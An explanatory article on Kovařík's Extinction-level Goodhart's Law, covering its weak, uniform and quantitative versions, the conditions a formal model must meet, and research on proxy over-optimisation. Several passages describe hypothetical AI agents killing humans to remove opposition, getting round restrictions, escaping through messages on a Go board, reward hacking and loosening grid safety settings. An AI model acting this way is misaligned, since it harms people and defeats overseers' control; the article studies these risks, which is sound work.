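# Vojtěch Kovařík on Extinction-level Goodhart's Law: its weak and quantitative versions, and the law as a property of environments

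## Goodhart's law, AI risk and the paper behind the posts

Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is the hypothesis that virtually any specified goal, pursued to the extreme by an optimiser, results in human extinction. The AI safety researcher Vojtěch Kovařík put it forward under that name in February 2024, in a set of forum posts and a paper with two co-authors. People had already worried that a powerful AI system could kill them by achieving the goal they gave it, if that goal differed even slightly from what they wanted. Kovařík wanted to clarify exactly what the hypothesis claims and what sort of mathematical model could help determine whether it is true.

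### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, when he was writing about monetary policy. His original wording, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), was that any observed statistical pattern tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The looser version in common use today is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

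School exams are a familiar case. When little depends on the results, pupils who score well mostly know the subject. Once a school ranks its teachers by their pupils' scores, teachers have a reason to drill exam technique, and scores can rise without pupils understanding the subject any better.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind such failures, all of which exams can illustrate. A score is part knowledge and part luck, so a school that admits only the top scorers also selects for luck (the "regressional" effect, which occurs with any inexact measure). A relationship that held among ordinary scores may break down at scores far beyond the usual range ("extremal"). A teacher who alters grades raises them without improving students' knowledge ("causal"). Other people may exploit the measure for their own aims, as when a tutoring firm obtains the questions ("adversarial").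 How much these effects matter depends on how much power someone puts into optimizing the measure, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant consider the problem especially critical for AI.

### Why a slightly wrong goal might be dangerous

Kovařík's version of the law relies on two terms. A *goal specification* is an actual attempt to describe a goal to an AI or other optimiser, such as a written instruction or a numerical reward. *Optimisation power* is how hard and how capably the optimiser pursues that goal. Kovařík defines it only informally, without a unit.

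The philosopher Sven Neth illustrates how the two interact in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), using an example from a family of models that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. Suppose the value of the world is x + y, where x is happiness, y is beauty, and neither can fall below zero. Resources are finite, so only states with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 are possible. Beauty is hard to measure, so the goal specification includes only happiness.

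Suppose the world starts with happiness x and beauty y both at 3, for a value of 6. Some resources are still unused, so the optimiser can raise happiness to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings the value to about 6.58. Any further increase in happiness reduces beauty. By x = 4, beauty has fallen to 2 and the value is back to 6. The optimiser continues because its goal contains no reason to stop, and it finishes at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a value of about 4.25.

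If the world begins at x = y = 2, with a value of 4, the same optimiser ends in the same corner and leaves the world slightly better than it was. Neth concludes that in such models an optimiser pushes whatever the goal omits down to its lowest possible level, but that this need not make things worse overall. Whether it does depends largely on how low that level is.

People who worry about extinction think it is very low in the real world. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, observed that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If the composition of the atmosphere is one of those variables, an extreme value is lethal. A weak optimiser with the same mistake in its goal might never get near that value, and the mistake would then do little harm.

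### Kovařík and the 2024 sequence

Kovařík has a PhD in mathematics and worked on game theory, particularly games of imperfect information, before moving to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University. He now works at Czech Technical University and Charles University in Prague, according to the website of his current project, Understanding the Limitations of AI Oversight.

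Kovařík's posts on the law form a sequence, *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, on the forum LessWrong. He gives three aims for it, roughly in order of importance. The first is advocacy. He thinks quite a few people doubt that AI could cause extinction because nobody has described the threat rigorously. If good formal models of the threat are exceedingly hard to build even when the threat is real, their absence is weaker evidence against it than the doubters suppose, and he hoped that better communicators would explain this to a wider public. The second aim is to supply simple concepts for discussions of alignment, above all a version of the law that a sceptic could accept while believing that the dangerous amount of optimisation is unattainable in practice. The third is to set out a research agenda. Several of his concepts have only informal definitions, and he offers the posts as a sketch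 of the examples and theorems that a proper theory would have to contain.

Most of the concepts are in two posts. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates claims about unlimited optimisation from claims about how much optimisation is dangerous. *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law as a Property of the Environment* treats the law as true or false of a particular model, and conjectures that it is false in models that are reasonably accurate but simple enough to analyse. The rest of the sequence is an announcement of the paper and two posts that present its method and apply it to AI.

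All five appeared within half an hour on 21 February 2024. Kovařík's GreaterWrong author page, under the name VojtaKovarik, lists the post on weak and quantitative versions at 17:38 UTC, the post on environments at 17:56 and the announcement of the paper at 18:07. The first of these also appears on the author page of Ida Mattsson, a co-author of the paper, so it is presumably joint work. Kovařík wrote the post on environments in the first person singular. He credits many of its ideas to Chris van Merwijk, the paper's other co-author, but notes that van Merwijk had not been able to approve the text.

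*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) is slightly older than the posts. Its record on the preprint server arXiv has a submission date of 2 February, though Kovařík says arXiv kept the paper on hold for about two months.

### The argument for the law

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) considers only the danger that somebody builds or deploys, by mistake, a powerful AI agent whose goals do not match the designers' intentions. It leaves aside deliberate misuse and slower, society-wide risks. It also assumes an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, without claiming that such an agent is realistic.

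They turn to theory because nobody should test the extinction hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if the risk exists. So they set out a four-step argument for the law and ask what it would take to check it on paper.

1. **People specify their values imperfectly.** Concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" depend on abstractions that are hard to express in terms of fundamental physics. An AI with the goal of maximising the number of smiling humans might notice that microscopic pictures of smiling humans, enough of them to fill the solar system, satisfy the specification even better.
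2. **A wrong goal gives reasons to disrupt the environment.** An agent can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources. The tiny pictures are harmless in themselves, but the best way to make a vast number of them might be to dismantle large parts of the Earth.
3. **Extreme disruption kills people.** Humans need their bodies and their surroundings intact. They would also object to much of the disruption, which could give the agent a reason to get rid of them beforehand.
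4. **Restrictions fail against a strong enough agent.** The real world offers ample ways to get round whatever limits the designers place on its actions.

Kovařík and colleagues do not claim that any of this is new. They consider it representative of earlier arguments by Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. They also point to Alex Turner's closely related "catastrophic convergence conjecture", according to which the best strategies for unaligned goals tend to be catastrophic because they involve seeking power.

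The argument needs all four steps, so a critic has to refute only one, but some of the obvious objections conflict with another step. For example, a critic might accept that an AI would want to remove human opposition, but suggest that it would confine people instead of killing them. Kovařík and colleagues answer that killing is likely to take fewer resources, much as executing a criminal takes fewer than jailing one, and that an AI that preferred confinement would already have absorbed a good part of human values. That is doubtful if, as another step claims, people specify their values imperfectly.

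Another natural reply is to keep correcting the goal along the way. The best-known method of this type is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output. Kovařík and his co-authors see significant promise in such methods. But they argue that continuous training on human feedback itself amounts to a goal, roughly to maximise human approval over the long term, and that a strong enough optimiser can take that goal too far as well. Their answer concerns the extreme case, so correction may still work well enough at the levels of optimisation people actually reach.

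### The Moon rocket

The paper's method is easiest to see in its non-AI example. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss because it is pointed straight at the Moon's current position and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away. They agree to settle the matter with a formal model and have to choose one.

The model is meant to test Bob's argument, so it must include the things that argument depends on. It has to represent the direction of the rocket and of the Moon, let the Moon change position, and track how long the rocket takes to get to where the Moon was. If the Moon stands still in the model, the rocket will hit it every time, and Alice will learn nothing about Bob's objection. The model doesn't have to predict the flight accurately, so a flat drawing with no gravity might do.

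Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. Bob's argument cannot rule out that the rocket will land on the Moon for some reason that he and Alice never discussed. The requirements on the list can rule models out, but a model that meets all of them can still be useless. For example, one model in the paper includes a moving Moon, a direction and a travel time, but not the Moon's diameter, so it cannot be used to determine whether the rocket hits.

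### What a model of AI extinction would need

The authors apply the method to the four-step argument and get one necessary condition per step, labelled NC1 to NC4. They add two conditions that do not depend on the argument. NC0 requires an honest attempt at accuracy, and FS ("formally solvable") requires that experts be able to work out the model.

| Condition | What it demands of the model | A case that fails it |
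|---|---|---|
| NC0 | Somebody designed or chose it mainly as a reasonably accurate picture of the thing under study | Chess, as a metaphor for a war between medieval kingdoms |
| NC1 | Concepts that matter to people, such as "human" or "harm", are not basic building blocks | A model whose only actions are "help" and "harm" |
| NC2 | The agent can modify or dismantle virtually any part of the environment | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
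| NC3 | Some outcomes stand for human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant, uninhabited part of the universe |
| NC4 | The environment has at least one feature that could let an agent get round restrictions | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |
| FS | Outstanding experts could find near-optimal strategies for each goal of interest, and prove that they are near-optimal | The real world, or a simulation of it on Newtonian physics |

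NC0 concerns how someone arrived at the model. Alice and Bob could not make up a number for the speed of the Moon and then treat the result as evidence. The condition is fairly permissive, since a crude model can meet it if they tried to make it accurate.

Lacking FS has a different effect from lacking the other features. Researchers can no longer prove things about the model, but they can still run experiments in it. Simple toy problems and some variants of poker satisfy FS, but such models tend to lack the other features. The real world has all the other features but doesn't satisfy FS.

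The question in the paper's full title, *Invisible to Science?*, arises because each of the conditions NC1 to NC4 seems to make a model more complicated, while FS requires it to stay simple. If no model can do both, a rigorous theoretical test of the argument may be extremely difficult, and testing it by experiment may require building ever more powerful AI. Kovařík and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI may be something existing scientific methods cannot detect, whether or not the danger is real.

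The authors raise the possibility that any model meeting all four conditions, NC1 to NC4, must be too complex to solve, but they do not prove it. Their examples show only that none of the conditions is redundant, by giving for each one an environment that lacks it but has the other three. The authors also suggest that researchers might avoid the problem by splitting the question into independent parts and studying each in a model of manageable size. The conditions come from one particular argument for extinction, and a different argument could require different features, although the authors expect their conditions to carry over to a range of alternatives.

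Kovařík and his co-authors take no position on whether the law is true. They deliberately keep its definition loose and leave a formal one to future work. They also stress that, even if true, the law would lead to actual extinction only given arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may never be achievable in practice.

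## The first post: weak, uniform and quantitative versions

People who agree that "optimising a misspecified goal will kill everyone" may mean different things by it. In *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, Kovařík distinguishes three of the possible meanings. The definitions are informal and meant only to show how these meanings differ.

### The definitions

The *weak version* is the law's basic claim that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. The *uniform version* is the claim that there is a level of optimisation power beyond which pursuing virtually any goal specification results in extinction. A *quantitative version* is any claim that relates a goal specification and the optimisation power behind it to how good or bad the outcome is.

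The weak and uniform versions differ in the order of their quantifiers. Write G for a goal specification, O for an amount of optimisation power, ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is":

- Weak: (∀G) (∃O) pursuing G with power O leads to extinction.
- Uniform: (∃O) (∀G) pursuing G with power O leads to extinction.

In the weak version, the dangerous amount of power can depend on the goal. The uniform version requires one amount that is dangerous for all the goals, so it implies the weak version. The converse does not hold, just as every lock can have a key without there being a master key.

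"Weak" refers partly to this order of quantifiers and partly to the fact that the claim concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation.

"Virtually any" allows for exceptions, and Kovařík names two kinds. The first is trivial goals that give an AI no reason to do much, such as "take the shut-down action now" or a goal that rates every course of action equally. The second is a perfect specification of human values, including their quirks and inconsistencies. Kovařík expects this to be possible with enough effort, but the effort could be prohibitive.

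Kovařík means "extinction" literally. Some readers wanted the definition to cover outcomes as bad as extinction or worse, and he would call that version "existential". He considered the catchier name "Catastrophic Goodhart's Law", but feared that people would take "catastrophe" as a metaphor.

### From the weak version to the uniform one

A footnote to the post gives an argument that the weak version implies the uniform one. For each goal G, let O_G be the smallest amount of optimisation power at which pursuing G causes extinction. The largest O_G over all goals should be enough to make every goal lethal, which is what the uniform version claims.

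Kovařík accepts the argument except where the thresholds have no upper limit. Suppose an endless list of goals has thresholds of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each threshold is finite, so the weak version is true. But for any amount of power, some goal on the list is still survivable at that amount, so the uniform version is false. Such a list is quite natural if designers can always raise the threshold by putting more work into the specification.

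The argument also requires that more power never makes a goal safer. Suppose an agent wants metal. With a power of 10, it strips the Earth and kills everyone, but with a power of 500, it finds asteroids easier to mine and leaves the Earth alone. If the other goals have thresholds of 100 and 1,000, the largest threshold is 1,000, and at that level the metal-seeking agent is harmless.

Even where the argument works, its conclusion can mislead. If three goals have thresholds of 10, 100 and 1,000, the uniform version establishes danger only from 1,000 upwards. Someone who took that as a safety limit might pursue the first goal with a power of 500, fifty times the lethal amount. Kovařík raises this objection himself, noting that in practice the smallest amount that is dangerous for a given goal is what matters, and only a quantitative version provides it.

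### What a quantitative version would answer

For any given goal, Kovařík wants to know how much optimisation it takes before going further makes things worse, before the result is worse than not optimising at all, and before everyone dies. He also asks whether to expect warning shots, meaning harm that is serious enough to alert people but leaves them able to respond. Lastly, he asks whether people can optimise until things start to get worse, improve the goal, and repeat.

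A toy curve, made up for this reference, shows how these questions connect. Suppose the value of the outcome is O − εO², where O is optimisation power and ε measures how wrong the goal is, and that extinction occurs when the value falls to −20.

| Error in the goal (ε) | Value peaks at O = | Value is back to zero at O = | Extinction at O = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | about 117 |
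| 0.001 | 500 | 1,000 | about 1,020 |

A better goal raises all three thresholds but shrinks the warning margin relative to the power in use. When ε is 0.1, power has to double between the point where optimisation becomes useless and the point where it becomes fatal. An increase of 17% is enough when ε is 0.01, and about 2% when ε is 0.001. The relative margin shrinks because the curve always crosses zero at the same slope, losing one unit of value per unit of power, and gets steeper from there.

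Whether people get a warning also depends on the size of the steps. Suppose ε is 0.01 and each new AI system has twice the power of the last, starting from 4. The value rises with every system up to a power of 64, where it is about 23. The next system has a power of 128 and kills everyone. If the series had started from 3, the system with a power of 96 would have lowered the value from about 25 to 4, a clear warning. With the worse goal, where ε is 0.1, doubling the power from a low starting point always lowers the value before the fatal step.

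Repeated correction works on this curve if people stop near the peak. They could stop at a power of 5, reduce ε from 0.1 to 0.01, and safely continue to 50. They would need to see the value falling, raise the power in small steps, and have an agent that lets them change its goal.

The curve assumes that the outcome and the error in the goal can each be reduced to one number. It also assumes that every error is eventually fatal, so it is not evidence for the weak version. A curve that flattened out after its peak could leave a wide margin before extinction or never reach it.

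### Could a sceptic accept the weak version?

Kovařík gives three reasons why the weak version could be true while AI poses no actual danger of extinction:

1. The dangerous amounts of optimisation power may be unreachable in practice.
2. People may give AI systems goals that do not lend themselves to unlimited optimisation. An AI that follows a rule or tries to act virtuously may not be maximising anything, and if it cannot trade some of its values off against others, extreme Goodhart effects may not arise.
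3. Correcting the goal repeatedly may be enough to avoid catastrophe.

He therefore regards the weak version as a conservative claim that sceptics of AI risk might accept.

That is plausible for a sceptic who thinks the dangerous amounts are out of reach, or that people will correct the goal in time. Rule-following is a harder case. In the companion paper, Kovařík and colleagues allow a goal to be based on a moral rule, provided the rule ranks the options well enough to single out the best actions, so the law applies to such goals too. Anyone who expects an AI with such a goal to stay harmless under any amount of optimisation has to treat that goal as an exception, and with enough exceptions "virtually any" no longer means much.

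Other sceptics will reject the claim about the limit itself, which goes well beyond Goodhart's law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that Goodhart mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation need not always reduce performance on the real target. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example. If a score is always too high by the same constant, it is inaccurate but still ranks every option correctly, so picking the option with the highest score does no harm.

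A defender of the law could reply that a goal with the right ranking is as good as a perfect one and belongs among the exceptions. A more serious counterexample would be a goal that ranks some outcomes wrongly but whose pursuit leads to an outcome humanity survives, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. The four-step argument for the law is meant to show that such errors are more dangerous in the real world. A sceptic who rejects one of its steps, for instance because some restrictions might hold against any agent, has little reason to accept the weak version. The weak version is common ground only with sceptics who find the argument convincing but doubt that anyone will reach the dangerous amounts.

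### How Goodhart effects grow with optimisation

Researchers have worked on several of the post's quantitative questions, each time using a concrete measure of optimisation. None of the results below has human extinction as an outcome.

One line of work began in 2023, before the post, when two contributors to the Alignment Forum analysed a proxy that equals the true value plus an independent random error. They modelled optimisation as keeping only the options whose proxy score clears a bar, then raising the bar. If large errors are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, the expected true value keeps rising with the bar. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are less rare, and its tail is heavier than that of the true value, the top scores come almost entirely from error. The expected true value then falls back to what it would have been without any selection. They called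 this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is no worse than picking at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how selective one can safely be when using a proxy. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the true goal and its errors are normally distributed, their approximate formula implies that it stays informative until someone picks out roughly the best one in 50 billion options. With the same correlation but errors that follow a heavy-tailed power law, being choosier than the top 14% can already be counterproductive. In that case, selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They also construct a case in which the size of the errors depends on the true value and the expected value falls without lower limit.

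The word "weak" means something different in these papers than in Kovařík's post. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the proxy is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) revise these definitions in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In their weak case the expected true value stays short of its maximum, and in their strong case it goes to its minimum. They add a "benign" case, in which the proxy stops being informative but the true value still reaches its maximum. None of these definitions depends on the order of quantifiers. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, Kovařík's weak version is closest to their strong one.

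Majka and El-Mhamdi also derive a rate of decline, which is the sort of relation a quantitative version would contain. In one of their examples, large errors tend to occur where the true value is small. The expected true value then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the bar and a larger b means fewer extreme errors. Doubling the bar divides the expected true value by four when b is 3 and by sixteen when b is 5. Rarer extreme errors make the decline faster in this example, whereas they make it milder when errors are independent.

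Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study when further optimisation of a language model's answers stops helping. In the simplest method they consider, a model writes n answers and a reward model, trained to predict quality, picks the best, so a larger n means more optimisation. They prove that under common conditions, as n grows, the true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once. Where it rises and then falls, they call the peak the "hacking threshold", and they provide an algorithm that finds it from a sample of reward-model and true scores. Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the decline in their setting.

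Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that such methods can protect people from general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody has a mathematical description of the gap between what developers intend and what a trained system does. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. If they are right, people may find the peak only by passing it, and human safety would depend on how much further optimisation it takes to cause extinction.

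Neth gives a condition under which optimising ends up worse than doing nothing. Some feature that the proxy omits must currently be above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the present one. The condition settles where optimisation ends up, but Neth points out that working out how soon it gets there would require adding assumptions to the model about the path the optimiser takes.

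### A theorem about catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contains the closest formal result to the law. It considers an AI that judges outcomes by a proxy fixed in advance. To define catastrophe, the paper compares two ways of acting in ignorance. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a random scoring rule rearranges the world into something unrecognisable. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of those two outcomes.

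According to the main theorem, a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's preferences if a fully capable agent is to stay above the safety threshold. D is a standard measure of the gap between that threshold and the value an arbitrary proxy would achieve, and p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The bound depends on p because circumstances may rule out any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives, roughly 1/p of them.

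So "virtually any" proxy means, precisely, every proxy with too little information. How much information is enough depends on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary proxy achieves about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or some 290 megabytes, which is small compared with modern training data. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures. For an AI that maintains a company's software, their rough guess is that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

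Like the weak version, the theorem concerns an agent at the limit of capability. A companion result, "Goldilocks' Law", covers limited optimisation. Under a mild condition, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than the harmless baseline, however few bits the designer can communicate. The proof does not specify that amount.

The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another, though a second version allows for groups of outcomes with equal value. "Catastrophe" also includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. In one example, an AI manages a power grid and reduces recorded outages by loosening the safety settings that trigger shutdowns, which risks a catastrophic blackout.

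The theorem assumes a proxy fixed in advance, so it doesn't settle whether repeated correction would help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this on a small language model, with a much larger reward model standing in for human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected new judgements of the model's answers, retrained the proxy on them and optimised the model against it again. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and pooling the judgements from all rounds worked best. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up. A bad round in this experiment produced only poor answers, so it never prevented the proxy from being corrected in another round.

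## The second post: the law as a property of an environment

Kovařík's second post proposes a way to say which states of a formal model count as human extinction, so that people can ask whether the law is true of a particular environment. They need such a definition because these models contain no humans. The rules of chess describe pieces on a board, and a gridworld, a simple test environment for AI, is a set of squares on which an agent moves.

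### From states to extinction

A model's *state space*, Ω, is the set of all its states. The simplest option, which Kovařík considers lazy, would be to pick a subset of Ω and stipulate that these states are extinction. This only moves the difficulty to choosing the subset, and because nothing constrains that choice, he doubts that the approach would lead to any results.

Instead, he adds an *interpretation*, φ, which maps each state in Ω to a state of the more complex thing the model represents. For example, when someone uses arithmetic to keep track of apples, φ maps the number 7 to a box with seven apples in it. For questions about extinction, φ maps each state of the model to a possible state of the real world. Nobody can write such a mapping down as a mathematical function, so Kovařík settles for an informal description that people refine when a question depends on the details. If the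 box breaks under 200 apples, they can add that φ maps any number from 200 up to apples on the ground.

An *extinction-level outcome* is a state ω in Ω for which φ(ω) is a world state in which every person on Earth is dead. Kovařík rules out any mitigating circumstance, such as everybody having moved to Mars.

Kovařík does not require an interpretation φ to be accurate or even sensible. On its own, φ therefore restricts the set of extinction states no more than a stipulation would, because for any subset of Ω, some φ maps exactly those states to extinction. But an interpretation also makes a claim about the world that other people can dispute. For example, someone who says that checkmate stands for the end of humanity has to defend that reading.

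A model can have several interpretations. A chess position can represent the state of a game between two friends or of a war between two medieval kingdoms. Kovařík wants people to stick to one interpretation at a time, so that nobody defends a claim under one interpretation and then uses it under another.

The mapping is also applied to each state without its history. Kovařík's example is a superintelligent AI that can affect the world only by playing legal moves in a game of Go. It could arguably still take over by spelling out messages to its opponent on the board. No single position contains the whole conversation, so Ω would have to consist of entire game histories to represent this danger, which would make the model much harder to analyse.

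### Goals and the set G_ext

Kovařík finds it unclear how a goal specification leads to an ordering of outcomes. He sets the problem aside by treating a goal specification as if it were a complete ranking of the states in Ω. In a complete ranking, for any two states, either one is above the other or they are tied.

A goal g *incentivises extinction-level Goodharting* if there is a threshold in its ranking beyond which every outcome is extinction-level:

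- (∃ω₀ ∈ Ω) (∀ω ∈ Ω) if ω is at least as high as ω₀ in g, then ω is an extinction-level outcome under φ.

G_ext(Ω, φ) is the set of all goals with this property. In a finite model, a goal is in G_ext exactly when all its top-ranked states are extinction-level. A goal that ranks all states equally is therefore not in G_ext as long as the model has a safe state, which agrees with the first post's exception for trivial goals. The threshold matters in infinite models, where a goal such as "as many paperclips as possible" may have no best state, but every state with more than a certain number of paperclips may be lethal.

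The weak version of the law is now the statement that G_ext(Ω, φ) is large. Kovařík does not define "large", and whether the law is true can depend on the definition.

### Two meanings of "large"

The following example is this reference's own. An agent stands on one of nine cells, one of which contains a button, so Ω has nine states. φ maps the state where the agent is on the button to human extinction, and the other eight to a world where people are alive. A ranking of the states without ties is in G_ext exactly when the button state comes first. There are 9! = 362,880 such rankings, and the button state comes first in 8! = 40,320 of them, or 1 in 9.

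If eight of the cells have buttons, the share of strict rankings in G_ext rises to 8 in 9, but the short instruction "go to the cell without a button" still picks out the safe state. G_ext is therefore large if we count goals, but not if we measure how hard it is to specify a safe one.

The count also depends on how the modeller describes the world. In the one-button version, an agent that steps on the button and then walks off ends up in a state where, under φ, everyone is alive. To correct this, Ω has to record whether the agent has ever pressed the button. That gives eight states in which it has not and nine in which it has, and all nine are lethal.

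| Version | States | Lethal states | Strict rankings in G_ext | A short safe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button | 9 | 1 | 11% | "Stay off the button" |
| Eight buttons | 9 | 8 | 89% | "Go to the cell without a button" |
| One button, with a record of whether the agent has pressed it | 17 | 9 | 53% | "Never press the button" |

The share of strict rankings in G_ext always equals the share of states that are lethal. Kovařík's definition also includes rankings with ties, which changes the figures to about 7.7% with one button and 84.6% with eight.

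Kovařík himself suggests in a footnote that something like the following might be true of the real world: G_ext contains every non-trivial goal that humanity could specify if the whole Earth made doing so its main priority for five years, with no progress in AI in the meantime. He considers the first post's other exception, a perfect specification of human values, unrealistic.

This version covers only goals that people could actually specify, and it allows only trivial exceptions. A single nontrivial safe goal among them would refute it. In the eight-button world, "go to the cell without a button" is such a goal.

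### What the definition leaves out

Although Kovařík calls the law a property of the environment, his definition uses only the states and their meanings. It does not include the transitions between states, the states an agent can reach, or the agent's optimisation power.

These omissions can make the definition include harmless goals and exclude dangerous ones. If the only button is behind a wall, a goal that ranks the button first is in G_ext, although the agent can never press it. If the wall instead surrounds a safe cell, a goal that ranks this cell first and the button second is not in G_ext, because its top-ranked state is safe. But a capable agent cannot reach the cell, so it goes to the button and everyone dies. A real goal could have the same flaw if its ideal outcome is physically impossible.

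Limiting Ω to reachable states would deal with both examples, but which states are reachable depends on where the agent starts and what it can do.

The definition includes optimisation power only indirectly, through getting above a threshold in the ranking. It has no measure of how hard that is, so it can express the weak version of the law but not a quantitative one.

### The conjecture and its cases

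Kovařík conjectures that the law is false in every existing formal environment that is informative about reality, and possibly in every such environment that is easy to formalise. In his overview of the sequence, *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, he says less tentatively that the law is false, with some caveats, in any environment simple enough for formal analysis. He leaves open whether it is true in the real world. The companion paper reaches a similar conclusion separately, from the conditions that a useful model has to meet.

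The conjecture would be plainly wrong without some requirement of accuracy, because if φ maps every chess position to the Earth exploding, every goal is in G_ext. The conjecture is also specifically about extinction. Ordinary Goodhart effects occur even in very simple models, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that they can be harmful in a model that contains little more than a true goal and a random error.

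Chess, as a game between two friends, has no extinction-level outcomes, so G_ext is empty. It is also empty if chess is a metaphor for a medieval war, because some positions represent many deaths but none represents the death of everyone. A superintelligent AI inside a chess program might still hack its way out and destroy the world, but the model has no states that represent this. Kovařík expects the same to be true of nearly every traditional model in computer science, because their designers kept them as simple as possible and were not interested in extinction.

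*Civilization*, Sid Meier's strategy game about humanity's long-term development, contains states that could stand for extinction, but its designers mainly wanted it to be fun, not accurate. Kovařík also expects that specifying constraints to keep an AI away from those states would not be intractably hard. G_ext is therefore not empty, but he does not consider it large.

Models in AI alignment research often include a catastrophe on purpose, as in a gridworld with a big red button that causes extinction. The designer can penalise every state in which the agent is on the button. Kovařík thinks this approach works for nearly every relevant model he can think of. A formal model of a catastrophe has to specify which states are catastrophic, and the designer can use that specification to give the AI a huge penalty for reaching them.

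He applies this reasoning to the resource model behind Neth's example of happiness and beauty. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes. The designer can include only some of them in the AI's goal, because listing them all is intractable. If the optimisation settles on a final state, the attributes missing from the goal end up at their minimum, as in Neth's example.

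One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the goal is the sum of the first two. The optimiser then sets those two to about 7.07 each and the other two to zero, for a total value of about 14.1.

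Kovařík's solution is to have the AI maximise whichever attribute is smallest. In this example, that gives 5 of each and a total value of 20, the highest possible.

His solution uses all L attributes, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer cannot use them all. Suppose φ maps every state with an attribute at its minimum to extinction. (This interpretation is an addition, since they measure harm as low value and do not mention extinction.) Then every goal they allow in the recommendation example is in G_ext, and the law is true. The law is false, at least in terms of difficulty, if the designer can use any ranking, as Kovařík's definition permits.

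Kovařík agrees that the model illustrates a real problem, because nobody has a complete list of the attributes that matter in the real world. But he argues that people who lived inside the model and had its formal description could easily specify a safe goal. Neth raises a related objection to one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, in which people keep changing which attributes the goal includes. This remedy requires people to be able to measure every attribute, and Neth doubts that people who could do that would need a proxy.

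Kovařík also constructs a model in which the law is true. Each state is an infinite sequence of digits. He chooses one sequence at random and defines φ to map it to utopia and every other sequence to extinction. Almost every state is lethal, as in the eight-button world, but here a designer would have to list infinitely many digits to specify the safe one. Kovařík calls the example silly because anyone could invent it whether or not aligning real AI is difficult.

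His last case is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that simulates something like our world. Such a model would arguably be informative, and the law might be true in it, but nobody can write down its description or would know what to do with it. It therefore doesn't contradict the conjecture, which concerns only models that people can analyse.

### Is the conjecture true by definition?

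Kovařík supports the conjecture with this list of examples but does not prove it. A proof would require defining "somewhat accurate", which he says he does not know how to do, and "easily formalisable", which could mean either easy to write down or easy to analyse. The Game of Life, for example, is easy to write down but hard to analyse. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, but patterns in it can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict what every pattern will eventually do.

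The companion paper's conditions NC0 (an honest attempt at accuracy) and FS (experts can solve the model) partly substitute for the two terms. But some of Kovařík's examples conflict with NC1, which rules out models with human concepts as basic building blocks. The red-button world fails this condition, and the resource model arguably does too, since its attributes are by definition the things people value. A safe goal is easy to specify in these models because they already contain the relevant concepts, and Kovařík and colleagues would consider them uninformative for the same reason. These examples are therefore weak evidence about what happens in informative models.

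Part of the conjecture follows from the definitions alone. Any environment with at least one state that is not extinction-level, including the real world, has a goal that ranks all such states equally and above all the extinction-level ones. This goal is not in G_ext. The difficulty of specifying it varies between environments.

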